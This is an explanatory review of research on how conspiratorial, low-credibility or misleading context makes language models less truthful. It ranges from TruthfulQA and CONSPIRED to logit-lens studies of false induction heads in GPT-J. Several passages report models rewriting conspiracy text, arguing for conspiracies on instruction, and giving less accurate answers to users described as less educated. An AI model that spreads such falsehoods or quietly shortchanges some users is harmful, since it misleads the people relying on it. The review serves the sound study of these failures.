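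The harmful prompt differs from the others in too many ways for the experiment to settle whether conspiratorial framing makes models repeat conspiracy theories. It has three demonstrations where the default has six, it lacks the example of declining to answer, and its answers are both false and conspiratorial. Lin and colleagues did not try a prompt with three false answers that share no outlook, such as giving H as the symbol for helium, which would have tested whether falsehood alone is enough. They also did not try a prompt with a conspiratorial tone but no false answers. Part of the loss could therefore be the ordinary effect of wrong demonstrations.

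The choice of questions also affects the numbers. While writing TruthfulQA, the researchers tested questions on this same GPT-3 model with the default prompt and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them, though by then they had a good idea of what GPT-3 got wrong.

This selection seems to understate the harm done by the conspiratorial prompt. Removing questions that GPT-3 answered correctly with the default prompt lowers the default score, which brings it closer to the conspiratorial one. Lin and colleagues report average truth scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with credit for partly true answers. Over all the questions, the default prompt scored 0.209 and the conspiratorial prompt 0.125, a gap of 0.084. On the 380 untested questions, the scores were 0.284 and 0.157, a gap of 0.127, which is about 50% larger.

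The selection of questions also limits the result. GPT-3 answered about four fifths of them falsely even with the default prompt, so few correct answers could become false. The eight-point drop from this low starting point is weak evidence of how many ordinary questions the same prompt would make GPT-3 answer falsely.

GPT-3 may also have failed these questions because of their odd wording, and not because people often write the false answers. In one of several checks, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question to turn it into plain trivia. For example, GPT-3 answered falsely that fortune cookies come from China, but correctly that chocolate chip cookies come from the United States. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the edited questions and generally worse on the originals. Rewording the originals without changing their meaning made little difference to the scores.

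The GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which were not used to filter the questions, also became less truthful with size. The largest was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one sixtieth as big. All this makes it likely that many of the false answers were imitative falsehoods, which the conspiratorial prompt may simply have made more probable. But the checks on wording compared models of different sizes, not different prompts, so we don't know whether that prompt would also have made GPT-3 answer incorrectly about chocolate chip cookies.

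### Rewriting conspiracy theories as journalism

The GPT-3 results are dated, because that model had no post-training to make it an accurate assistant and developers have since worked hard to prevent models from repeating well-known conspiracy theories. In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested how six later models handled conspiratorial text. They took 50 false claims from a fact-checking dataset, on subjects such as COVID-19 and vaccines. For each claim, they found the five most similar excerpts in a collection of online conspiracy articles and picked the most sensational one. They then asked every model to rewrite each claim and each chosen excerpt to sound more journalistic.

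The researchers sorted the responses into three groups. A model "complied" if it produced the rewrite without resistance, "equivocated" if it called the text false or problematic but still engaged with its premise, and "deflected" if it rejected the request outright. On average, the models complied with 40.3 per cent of requests to rewrite a conspiratorial excerpt and 19.7 per cent of requests to rewrite a fact-checked claim. The table gives the figures for four of the models.

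| Model | Complied: conspiratorial excerpt | Complied: fact-checked claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini | 42% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 22% |

A model that polishes a paragraph about a secret plot may still deny the plot when asked about it directly. Bates and colleagues count an uncritical rewrite as a failure because it passes on conspiratorial reasoning in more respectable prose. That worry is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't show that models gave wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

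The excerpts are 80 to 120 words long and the claims are single sentences, so they differ in length and register as well as in reasoning and content. Models may also have seen the fact-checked claims in training, together with their refutations. Bates and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but argue that length alone can't explain the results because the models responded so differently to identical inputs. DeepSeek-R1 deflected 2 per cent of the excerpts and 48 per cent of the claims, while Claude Sonnet 4 deflected 44 and 48 per cent respectively.

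That argument isn't quite enough, since one model could be more sensitive to length than another. And Claude complied much more often with the conspiratorial text, even though it rejected both kinds about equally often. The safest reading is that these assistants challenged short, familiar falsehoods more readily than longer conspiratorial passages, but the experiment can't separate the possible reasons.

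Failure to recognise conspiratorial reasoning doesn't seem to be the main reason models repeat it. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were about equally good at identifying its typical features, such as extreme suspicion of official accounts. Yet when asked to rewrite the excerpts, Claude deflected 44 per cent and GPT-4o only 6 per cent. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that some models correctly rejected a wrong draft solution to a problem but still did worse because they had read it.

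When Bates and colleagues ran GPT-4o on all 1,974 excerpts in the collection, it deflected 10.3 per cent of them. It was significantly more likely to deflect only when a text attributed evil motives to the conspirators or dismissed contrary evidence as part of the plot.

### Predicting what a believer would say

Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, tested conspiratorial framing more directly by putting conspiratorial beliefs in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. They tested four open models of 24 to 32 billion weights. They collected 126 statements from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure conspiratorial thinking, and sorted them into five themes, such as mistrust of science and the idea that nothing happens by coincidence. The models scored each statement from 1 (strong disagreement)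 to 5 (strong agreement).

With no beliefs added to the system prompt, the models' average agreement was 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public and 2.2 for statements about UFOs. The researchers listed statements from one theme in the system prompt and tested the models on the same theme or a different one. When they tested the same theme, they put 80 per cent of its statements in the prompt and kept the other 20 per cent for the test. Average agreement on the conspiratorial themes rose above 4.5. Agreement with two sets of control statements changed very little, so the models hadn't simply begun to agree with everything.

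However, the task was to predict how a survey participant would respond, given the listed beliefs. For someone who thinks that the public "is misled in order to hide great evil", a high score on other conspiratorial statements is probably the right prediction. The result shows that models can use some of a person's beliefs to predict what else that person is likely to believe. Source imitation would require this ability, but a model can have it without adopting the beliefs when it answers questions about the world.

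Agreeing with one of the statements isn't always a false answer either. One statement is that politicians usually don't reveal the true motives for their decisions, and people in an earlier survey agreed with it slightly more than the models did. The models also imitated conspiratorial people imperfectly. Giving them a conspiratorial profile slightly raised their agreement with statements about open-minded thinking, although Corso and colleagues note that conspiratorial and open-minded thinking tend not to go together in people.

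*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) tested whether belief in a single conspiracy theory affects a model's answers on other subjects. System prompts cast GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 as believers in one theory, for example that Barack Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign, and told them to let this outlook guide their answers without mentioning it. The questions were about politics in general and didn't refer to the theory.

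To detect a change, the researchers converted every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged these lists for the neutral prompt ($\mu_1$) and the believer's prompt ($\mu_2$). They then calculated the similarity of the two averages:

$$s = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert \mu_1 \rVert \, \lVert \mu_2 \rVert}$$

To test whether the similarity $s$ was lower than chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the responses between the two groups many times, recalculating $s$ each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles gave a similarity as low as the real one, they concluded that the prompt had changed the answers. For every model, the test detected at least 61 of the 62 conspiratorial prompts and gave at most one false positive in 38 comparisons where the prompt had stayed the same.

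So a belief about one supposed plot carried over to unrelated political questions. But the test picks up any consistent difference between the answers, so a change of emphasis counts as much as a false claim. The prompts also came close to telling the models to be biased, which makes the biased answers less surprising.

### Curious users and current assistants

People who use an assistant are more likely to ask it about a conspiracy theory they heard somewhere than to write its system prompt. In *Just Asking Questions* (2025), researchers audited seven chatbots by sending them scripted questions from a "casually curious" user. The nine theories ranged from old ones about President Kennedy's assassination to a new one that Democrats had engineered a hurricane. An early summary of the paper reports that the chatbots were less likely to have strict safeguards for the historical theories. All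 the questions came from the same curious user, so the audit compares chatbots and theories but doesn't measure how much a believer's phrasing would change the answers.

Tests from 2026 found large differences between assistants. In April, the technology news site 404 Media reported on a study in which researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with delusional beliefs. They tried this persona on GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the level of risk varied from one chatbot to another. (Long conversations can also draw a model into playing a mystic, which is a related but separate effect.)

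Modi (2026) tested whether six consumer assistants would generate health disinformation. Claude and ChatGPT resisted completely with every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini showed substantial weaknesses. This shows that some assistants have effective safeguards against false health claims, but the study didn't test whether Claude and ChatGPT would also answer accurately after a page of conspiratorial prose.

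*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across ten scenarios designed to measure belief in conspiracies, every model tested gave average ratings significantly above the neutral point of the scale. Comparing ratings with the neutral point can reveal a general leaning towards conspiratorial explanations, but not whether a conspiratorial prompt strengthens it.

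*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested explicit instructions, which are different from conspiratorial framing. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations, and GPT-5.2 did so in 21.4 per cent.

Without such an instruction, the misleading text's role in the prompt may matter a great deal. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies how a few harmful answers on a narrow subject can lead a model to misbehave on many others. This broad misbehaviour was more common when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue than when it presented them as evidence to consult. The effect also depended on the model and on what the answers contained. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar difference when they changed a false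 claim in the conversation history from a stated fact to an unverified quotation.

The harmful prompt in TruthfulQA is of the first type, because its three answers have the same form as the answer the model must give next. A user who pastes in a conspiracy article and asks whether it's accurate gives the model much the same claims, but as evidence. The article would probably mislead the model less, though this extrapolates from the finding in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, which is about harmful answers in general rather than conspiracy theories.

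## Does text that sounds unreliable make answers less true?

Bad writing in a pasted text can make a model's answer better or worse, because the model can treat the text as a set of claims to weigh or as a style to imitate. Suppose a user pastes in a misspelt post in capital letters which says that a common vaccine causes infertility, then asks whether it does. If the model gives less weight to claims from poor sources, this post should mislead it less than the same claim written in the style of a medical journal. If the model instead imitates the post, the bad writing should make its answer worse.

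A language model might respond to a disreputable style by discounting, which means giving a claim less weight because of where it seems to come from. This would protect the model's accuracy. The model might instead answer as the apparent author would, which is called source imitation and would lower its accuracy.

Discounting and source imitation require different experiments. Researchers test discounting by putting a false claim in the prompt and changing only its apparent source. To test source imitation, they have to leave the claim out and change only the writing style. A prompt with a false claim in a sloppy style could trigger both effects, and the accuracy score would then show only which was stronger.

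### The same false claims as tweets and research papers

Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, collected 20 false statements, such as "water itself is highly toxic". They had ChatGPT write each one up as a Twitter post, a blog, a news report and a research paper, then removed any hint that the texts were invented. Models read one text at a time and answered nine questions related to that text's false statement. Three were about the claim itself, three needed one step of reasoning (do people want to drink water when they are thirsty?) and three needed several steps (did life start in water?).

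Without the texts, ChatGPT answered more than 95 per cent of the questions correctly. With them, it answered 32.9 per cent of the direct questions correctly, 47.1 per cent of the one-step questions and 53.3 per cent of the more remote ones. Accuracy also varied with the style of the text. It was highest after the Twitter posts, fell with each step up in credibility, and was lowest after the research papers. Vicuna and Alpaca, two small open models, showed the same order. Discounting predicts this order, and if source imitation also occurred, its effect was weaker.

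The paper reports the ordering as highly significant, but there were only four styles, which can be ranked in 24 ways. Any particular order would therefore occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time in a single model. The same order in three models makes chance less likely, though all three were given the same texts.

Length is a bigger worry, because a research paper is much longer than a tweet and has more room to repeat the claim and invent support for it. The prompts also told the models to read the text and answer the question, so a model that called water toxic may just have been repeating the claim in the text. That would explain some of the overall drop in accuracy, but it's less obvious why it would make the styles differ.

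In another experiment, Bian and colleagues varied the named source separately from the style. They used opinions on debate topics, such as whether eSports should be in the Olympics, and labelled the same text as coming from "your best friend", "a stranger" or "your enemy". ChatGPT and Vicuna moved less towards the opinion when it was labelled as an enemy's, while the friend and stranger labels had about the same effect. But when the text was written as a research paper, the enemy label had no clear effect on ChatGPT. So a scholarly style could apparently offset a hostile source, at least on questions with no true answer.

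### Naming the source without changing the style

All these models date from 2023 or before. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 newer open models and removed style altogether. They gave each model two plain tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. Each table came with the name of an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. Because the subjects and sources were invented, the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about the facts or about a particular newspaper.

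For each pair of tables, the researchers calculated

$$P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability the model gives to the value in table A, $C$ is the prompt with no sources named, and $C'$ is the same prompt with sources. A positive number means that naming the sources moved the model towards table A. They ran every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option is in a certain position.

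All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one marked as having none. Eleven of them ranked government agencies and newspapers above private people and social media users. The combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second and the two kinds of individual last. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers. A private person's age, gender and academic title had only weak effects.

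This way of weighing sources seems sensible except when the same information appears twice. Schuster and colleagues paired a government table with a conflicting one from social media, then strengthened the support for the social media version in three ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
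| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |

Every model switched to the social media version when the same table appeared twice, whether two users posted it or one user posted it twice. Two users who agree are better evidence than one, but a user who repeats a table adds no evidence. The models still responded almost as strongly to one user repeating a table as to two users posting the same one, and they hardly responded when a second user's name was added to a single table. The number of times a claim appeared therefore mattered much more than the number of people behind it, which is hard to reconcile with careful weighing of evidence.

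Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Combining extra training with a prompt about credibility worked better on a small Gemma model, cutting the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent while keeping most of the preference for better sources.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model stated a significant preference opposite to the one it had shown when choosing between tables. So users can't reliably predict how a model will treat a source by asking the model.

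Of the experiments on source credibility, this one has the tightest controls, since only the named source changed. But neither table was true, so the experiment shows only which source's version a model picks when it hasn't learned the answer in training. A fact learned in training may be much harder to override.

### Facts the model already knew

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used real facts and counted a fact as known only if the model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then added misleading text from sources with low (such as friends), medium (blogs) or high credibility (academic papers and famous news outlets).

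The text misled in one of two ways. One version took true statements about the right answer and put the wrong name in them. The other was accurate but irrelevant. If the right answer was Newton, for example, it might be an authoritative passage about Leibniz.

Qwen3, a model with 30 billion weights, was less accurate with sources of medium or high credibility than with sources of low credibility. This agrees with Bian and colleagues' result and comes from a newer model and a strict test of prior knowledge.

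The drop was larger for facts that the model knew in isolation. Xu and colleagues asked about eight related questions for each fact and calculated a score

$$S = p_0 \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i \right)^{1/m}$$

where $p_0$ is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the same frequencies for the $m$ related questions. Since $p_0$ was 1 for every fact they kept, the score depended on the related questions. A single misleading passage with a stated source lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 99.4 to 75.2 per cent on the lowest-scoring 35 per cent of facts, and from 100 to 85.4 per cent on the highest-scoring 35 per cent. Answering a question correctly 30 times in a row therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer will survive an authoritative-looking passage, particularly if the model knows little else about the subject.

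The most recent models also treat claims differently depending on their source. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) covers seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. In each prompt, a user gave a false statement from an academic subject and asked for search terms or reading on it. Versions of a prompt differed only in the statement's attribution. Students said they got it from a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the Internet, while professors gave sources such as a colleague or their own research. The models objected less often to a statement from a textbook than to the same statement from a friend.

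Nobody in these conversations asked whether the statement was true, so a model that didn't object had not necessarily answered falsely. It might have objected if asked, and the models did object more often when users directly asked them to verify the statement. Professors fared no better than students. When models did object, they were sometimes more likely to tell students outright that the statement was wrong, while professors more often got a hint or a qualification.

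### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

The largest gap between a respectable and a disreputable setting comes from medicine. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested 20 models on false medical claims in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes their three sets of material. Doctors inserted one false recommendation into each real hospital discharge note in the first set, picked 140 examples of misinformation from online forums for the second, and checked the invented cases in the third.

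In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that language models told to identify anything medically wrong or fabricated accepted the false claim in 46.1 per cent of cases when it was in a discharge note, but in only about 8.9 per cent when it was in a Reddit post. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributed the difference to the apparent authority of the source.

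Authority may well be part of the explanation, but the comparison can't show how much, because content, style and source all changed together. Dennstädt writes that the notes contained "the same or similar" false information, but each set had its own claims. The forum posts repeated existing rumours, such as the benefits of rectal garlic. A model's training data probably includes refutations of many such rumours. The doctors' inventions were blander, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus, and a single false line may be easier to miss among the true details of a hospital note.

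Another part of the same study isolates the effect of authority better, because Omar and colleagues kept each claim the same and added an argument in its favour. Acceptance rose overall when the prompt said that a senior clinician with long experience confirmed the claim, but fell from nearly a third of cases to about an eighth when it said that many people supported the claim. The models apparently treated popularity as a warning sign, which is reasonable if claims defended this way are usually myths. But the clinician's support made no real difference to acceptance of the forum posts, perhaps because the models already classified those rumours as false.

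Models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o accepted 10.6 per cent of the false claims, and a small Gemma model accepted more than 60 per cent. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted over 45 per cent on average, while most with more than 30 billion accepted less than 25 per cent.

### Poor writing with nothing false in it

All the prompts so far contained a claim that could mislead the model, so they mainly test discounting. Prompts that sound unreliable but leave out the false claim are a better test of source imitation. Simhi and colleagues came close to this with their misspelt prompt about Bob, which had only a small effect. The blog-post prompt that Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 didn't make its answers visibly less true than using no prompt, but blog posts aren't necessarily careless, so this is better evidence about informal genres than about bad writing.

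In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a set of new questions after each of about 8,000 real conversations between volunteers and chatbots, then compared the answers that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave to different groups of people. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. In some of these areas, the answers differed significantly between groups on more than half of the questions. Older users, for example, were more likely to get answers in line with a conservative outlook.

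This is limited evidence that the way people write changes what a model tells them is true. Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. Each conversation also included a topic, the user's opinions and a chatbot's replies, any of which could have affected the next answer. With thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. For the medical and legal questions, the researchers deliberately chose those on which the models were least certain, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer.

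Kearney and colleagues also review earlier experiments that changed the dialect of a prompt. Models tended to do worse on several kinds of task, including logical and mathematical reasoning, when the text was in African American Vernacular English instead of standardised American English. Discounting can't explain this result, because the prompts don't assert a false answer. But the models may have done worse because they had seen less text in that dialect and processed it less well. Dialect also isn't a sign of unreliability, and a model that inferred a less accurate author from it would be reproducing a prejudice from its training text.

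### Telling the model who is asking

Describing the user is a simpler way to change the apparent quality of a conversation. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 short biographies of the person asking. They reported less accurate answers for people described as having little education or poor English.

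Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. They added one sentence in which the user gave an identity, such as "high school", "PhD", "teenager" or "unemployed", and tested 18 identities in six categories. In one experiment, Llama 3.3 chose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA. Its accuracy differed by up to 3.8 per cent between identities and was generally lower than when the user gave no identity.

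The largest gap among 18 groups exaggerates the typical effect, since it compares the two extremes. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the average distance from the mean,

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - \bar{s}|$$

where $s_i$ is the score with identity $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the mean score and $n$ is the number of identities. On TruthfulQA it was about 0.9 for Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, and 1.5 for gpt-oss-20B. Both of the latter write out reasoning before they answer, so reasoning did not remove the differences. Factual accuracy varied more with education than with any other category. But the formula ignores direction, so this figure alone doesn't show that less educated users got the worse answers.

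Telling models not to use the user's identity reduced the variation on TruthfulQA by only 11 per cent on average, and slightly increased it for gpt-oss. Having a model delete irrelevant details about the user before answering reduced the variation by 77 per cent. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that removing wrong drafts worked better than telling a model to ignore them.

These results show that a description with no false claims can make answers slightly less accurate. They aren't clear evidence of source imitation, though, because the description is of the user, and the assistant writes the answers. The errors might occur because the model answers as the described person would, because it tries to match what such a person believes, or because it oversimplifies for them. A better test would describe the author of the answers and leave the reader unspecified.

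The evidence that register alone causes source imitation is much weaker than the evidence for discounting. None of these experiments made the writing worse without changing the content and then tested whether the model gave false answers to questions it had known how to answer.

Researchers could easily test this by writing each question in careful prose, again with the spelling mistakes and slang of a careless post, and a third time with just as many random changes to the letters. The third version is needed because strange text might disrupt a model even if it suggests nothing about the author. If the model is imitating a careless writer, the careless version should cause more errors than the random one, and the extra errors should be mostly imitative falsehoods. If the problem is unfamiliar text, the random version should cause at least as many errors, and they should be more scattered.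 The effect might well be larger in a base model than in an assistant, since nobody has trained the base model to answer accurately whatever the user's spelling.

### Flawed code as context

Programming offers a more direct test, because researchers can check an answer by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), by Chen, Tworek and colleagues, introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct examples, even when the prompt also asked for correct code, and the gap grew with the size of the model.

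This resembles the switch into false answers quite closely. The model could write better code, since it did so after good examples, and the user had explicitly asked for correct code, so a misunderstanding of the request doesn't explain the worse code. Source imitation is a natural explanation. Files with bugs in one place tend to have bugs elsewhere, so a model that predicts the rest of a file well should predict more of them. A larger model might be better at detecting poor code, which would explain why the gap grew with size.

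However, buggy examples are also wrong demonstrations. A larger model might be better at picking up a regular error and repeating it, as the larger models did with the permuted labels in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The Codex result doesn't distinguish between repeating an error and imitating a careless programmer, because the error itself was the sign of carelessness.

A model that writes more bugs after seeing buggy code may be copying the bugs or inferring something about the programmer. Correct but ugly code would help separate these explanations. A prompt could contain functions that work but have misleading names, inconsistent layout and no comments. This code has no bugs to copy, so if the model introduced more bugs after it than after tidy code, it would probably have inferred something about the programmer. The test would also need a control with unusual but careful formatting,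 to rule out the possibility that unfamiliar formatting simply disrupts the model.

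## Where inside the network is the correct answer overridden?

A model shown false demonstrations may answer wrongly because it never works out the correct answer, or because its late layers replace a correct answer that earlier layers had reached. The final output alone can't distinguish these cases, but comparing it with predictions taken from the middle layers should. The middle-layer predictions should be more accurate than the final output if late layers replace the correct answer, and no more accurate if the model never reaches it.

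Halawi and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a model given false demonstrations encodes the right answer but imitates the demonstrations and outputs a wrong one. They tested this by reading predictions from every layer of 11 open models. Several later studies of misleading prompts build on their findings.

### Four ways to label the demonstrations

The models had between 410 million and 20 billion weights. Eight were base models, including GPT-J and Llama 2, and the other three were instruction-trained versions of GPT-J, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX. The 14 datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, news topics, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. For each model and dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts at each number of demonstrations, up to 40 (20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts less text).

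The demonstrations had correct labels, permuted labels, random labels, or an even mix of correct and permuted labels. Each prompt with permuted labels used the same permutation throughout. In a news task, for example, every article on world affairs might be labelled "sports" and every sports article "business". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower with half-correct labels.

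These figures are for "calibrated" accuracy, which corrects for a model's tendency to favour one label whatever the input. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 90 per cent for good film reviews and 65 per cent for bad ones. It would call every review positive, although its probabilities separate the two kinds. Halawi and colleagues therefore compared each label's probability with the median for that label over the dataset. If the median for "positive" is 75 per cent, a review at 90 counts as positive and one at 65 as negative. With $k$ labels, they set each label's threshold so that one input in $k$ exceeds it. Calibration makes the scores steadier, but an answer that counts as correct isn't always the one the model would print.

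GPT-J followed the regular error in the prompt rather than answering at random. The researchers tested this on the nine datasets with more than two classes, since with two classes every wrong answer fits the permutation. They counted how often GPT-J gave the exact wrong label given by the permutation. That rate rose steadily as they added demonstrations and had doubled after 40.

### Reading predictions layer by layer

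The researchers read the middle layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$. Written in full, with the rescaling (LayerNorm) and the conversion of scores into probabilities (softmax), the calculation is

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit.

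In the early layers of GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and permuted labels. In later layers, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct labels but declined with permuted ones. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the one where the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J it fell between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2, so it depended more on the model than on the task.

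"Overthinking the Truth" calls the late decline in accuracy "overthinking", meaning that a middle layer's prediction is more accurate than the final one. The term does not refer to the long written reasoning of newer models. With permuted labels, GPT-J's prediction at layer 16 was more accurate than its final output on all but one dataset. Llama 2 was more accurate at layer 19 than at the end on all 14 datasets. The instruction-trained models also overthought, and size made no clear difference.

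### How much accuracy do the late layers cost?

To measure how much better an early layer does, and not just on how many datasets, the researchers also removed everything after a fixed layer (16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX) and averaged the accuracy over the 14 datasets. They then removed only the late attention heads, or only the parts of the late layers that process each token separately. The table gives the results with permuted labels.

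| Model | Full model | Late layers removed | Only late heads removed | Only late per-token parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

Removing the late layers raised GPT-J's accuracy by ten points, GPT2-XL's by less than three and GPT-NeoX's by less than one. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gains for GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX could be due to chance. The cut-off may have been a poor choice for GPT-NeoX, since stopping at layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 datasets, including two toy tasks. Still, the clearest evidence for a late override comes from GPT-J, the same model from which the researchers later removed individual attention heads.

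Even in GPT-J, the late layers account for less than half of the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations. The full model scored 65.5 per cent with correct labels and 37.4 per cent with permuted ones, a gap of 28 points. Without the layers after layer 16, the scores were 64.0 and 47.7 per cent, a gap of 16 points. The description "right in the middle, wrong at the end" therefore applies to less than half of the false demonstrations' effect.

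In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads worked as well as removing whole layers, while removing the parts that process each token separately had almost no effect. This is expected if the harm comes from information in the demonstrations, because only attention heads can carry that information to the final token.

### False induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier match for the current token and copies the token that followed it. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that copy false labels in a similar way, even when the earlier input is only of the same kind as the current one. They call a head a false induction head if it attends mainly to the labels of earlier demonstrations, favours those attached to inputs of the same class as the current input, and makes the labels it attends to more probable as the answer.

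To measure the first two properties, they gave each head a prefix-matching score. Let $a_i$ be the share of its attention that the head puts on the label of demonstration $i$ when the model is processing the final input, and let $m$ be the number of classes. The score is

$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i$$

In a toy task, a model sorts words into plants, sports and animals, but the labels in the examples are permuted, so "tomato" and "garlic" are both labeled "sport". The final word, which the model must label, is "beet". If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels that follow plants, 0.1 on those that follow sports and 0.1 on those that follow animals, its score is $0.6 - (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5$. A head that puts 0.3 on each group gives labels more attention in total, but it scores $0.3 - (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0$ because its attention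 doesn't depend on the class of the input.

The scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layer. To test whether high-scoring heads cause the errors, the researchers set the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1 per cent of the total, to zero. This shrank the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9 per cent on average and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only about one point. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap and sometimes widened it. The researchers had picked the top five using only the toy task, so the improvement on the 14 real datasets can't come from choosing heads to suit those datasets.

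Removing the same five heads had less effect with other kinds of misleading label. It shrank the gap by 31 per cent with random labels and by 15 per cent with half-correct ones, while removing random heads widened it by 19 and 17 per cent respectively. A smaller effect makes sense for heads that copy labels from similar inputs, since half of the labels they copy are then correct.

Finally, the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's own output to see which labels it promoted. On the toy task, the five heads raised the logit of the permuted label by an average of 6.5 more than that of the correct label. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The five heads therefore clearly favored the permuted label, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret because the calculation rescales each head's output before converting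 it to logits.

### Did GPT-J know the right answer?

The drop from 47.7 to 37.4 per cent means that, for at least 10 per cent of inputs, GPT-J's middle layers favoured the right label but its output didn't. There is some reason to say that GPT-J knew those answers.

A linear probe would be weaker evidence than the logit lens, because it has thousands of numbers to work from and may learn to separate the classes in a way the model never uses. The logit lens is not trained. When it gives the right label, the layer already holds that label in the form the model's output step uses. Halawi and colleagues point out that this is a harder test to pass.

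They also tested whether GPT-J had just learned new meanings for the labels, in which case "positive" in a permuted prompt would be an arbitrary name for bad reviews and nothing would be false. On a dataset of film reviews, they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" and swapped those labels instead. Stopping early gave better than chance accuracy despite the false demonstrations when the labels were the real words, but not when they were letters. So the middle layers were using the ordinary meaning of "positive", which the demonstrations had not taught.

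However, this check used only one dataset, and its result allows a more modest interpretation. GPT-J may associate words like "dreck" with the label "negative" in its middle layers, before the demonstrations have had much influence. The late layers would then be adding misleading information about which answers the prompt calls for, rather than suppressing a settled judgement.

The late layers also sometimes reduced accuracy when the demonstrations were correct. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer still improved accuracy on most datasets across all the models. The average change was small (removing the late layers took GPT-J from 65.5 to 64.0 per cent and GPT-NeoX from 61.7 to 62.2), but the improvement on most datasets suggests that some overthinking comes from a general mismatch between predicting text and classifying it.

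The wording of the prompt also mattered. The researchers tried 15 formats for the film reviews with false labels. GPT-J's accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten formats, but not in four others. In the remaining format, the model did badly whatever the labels were.

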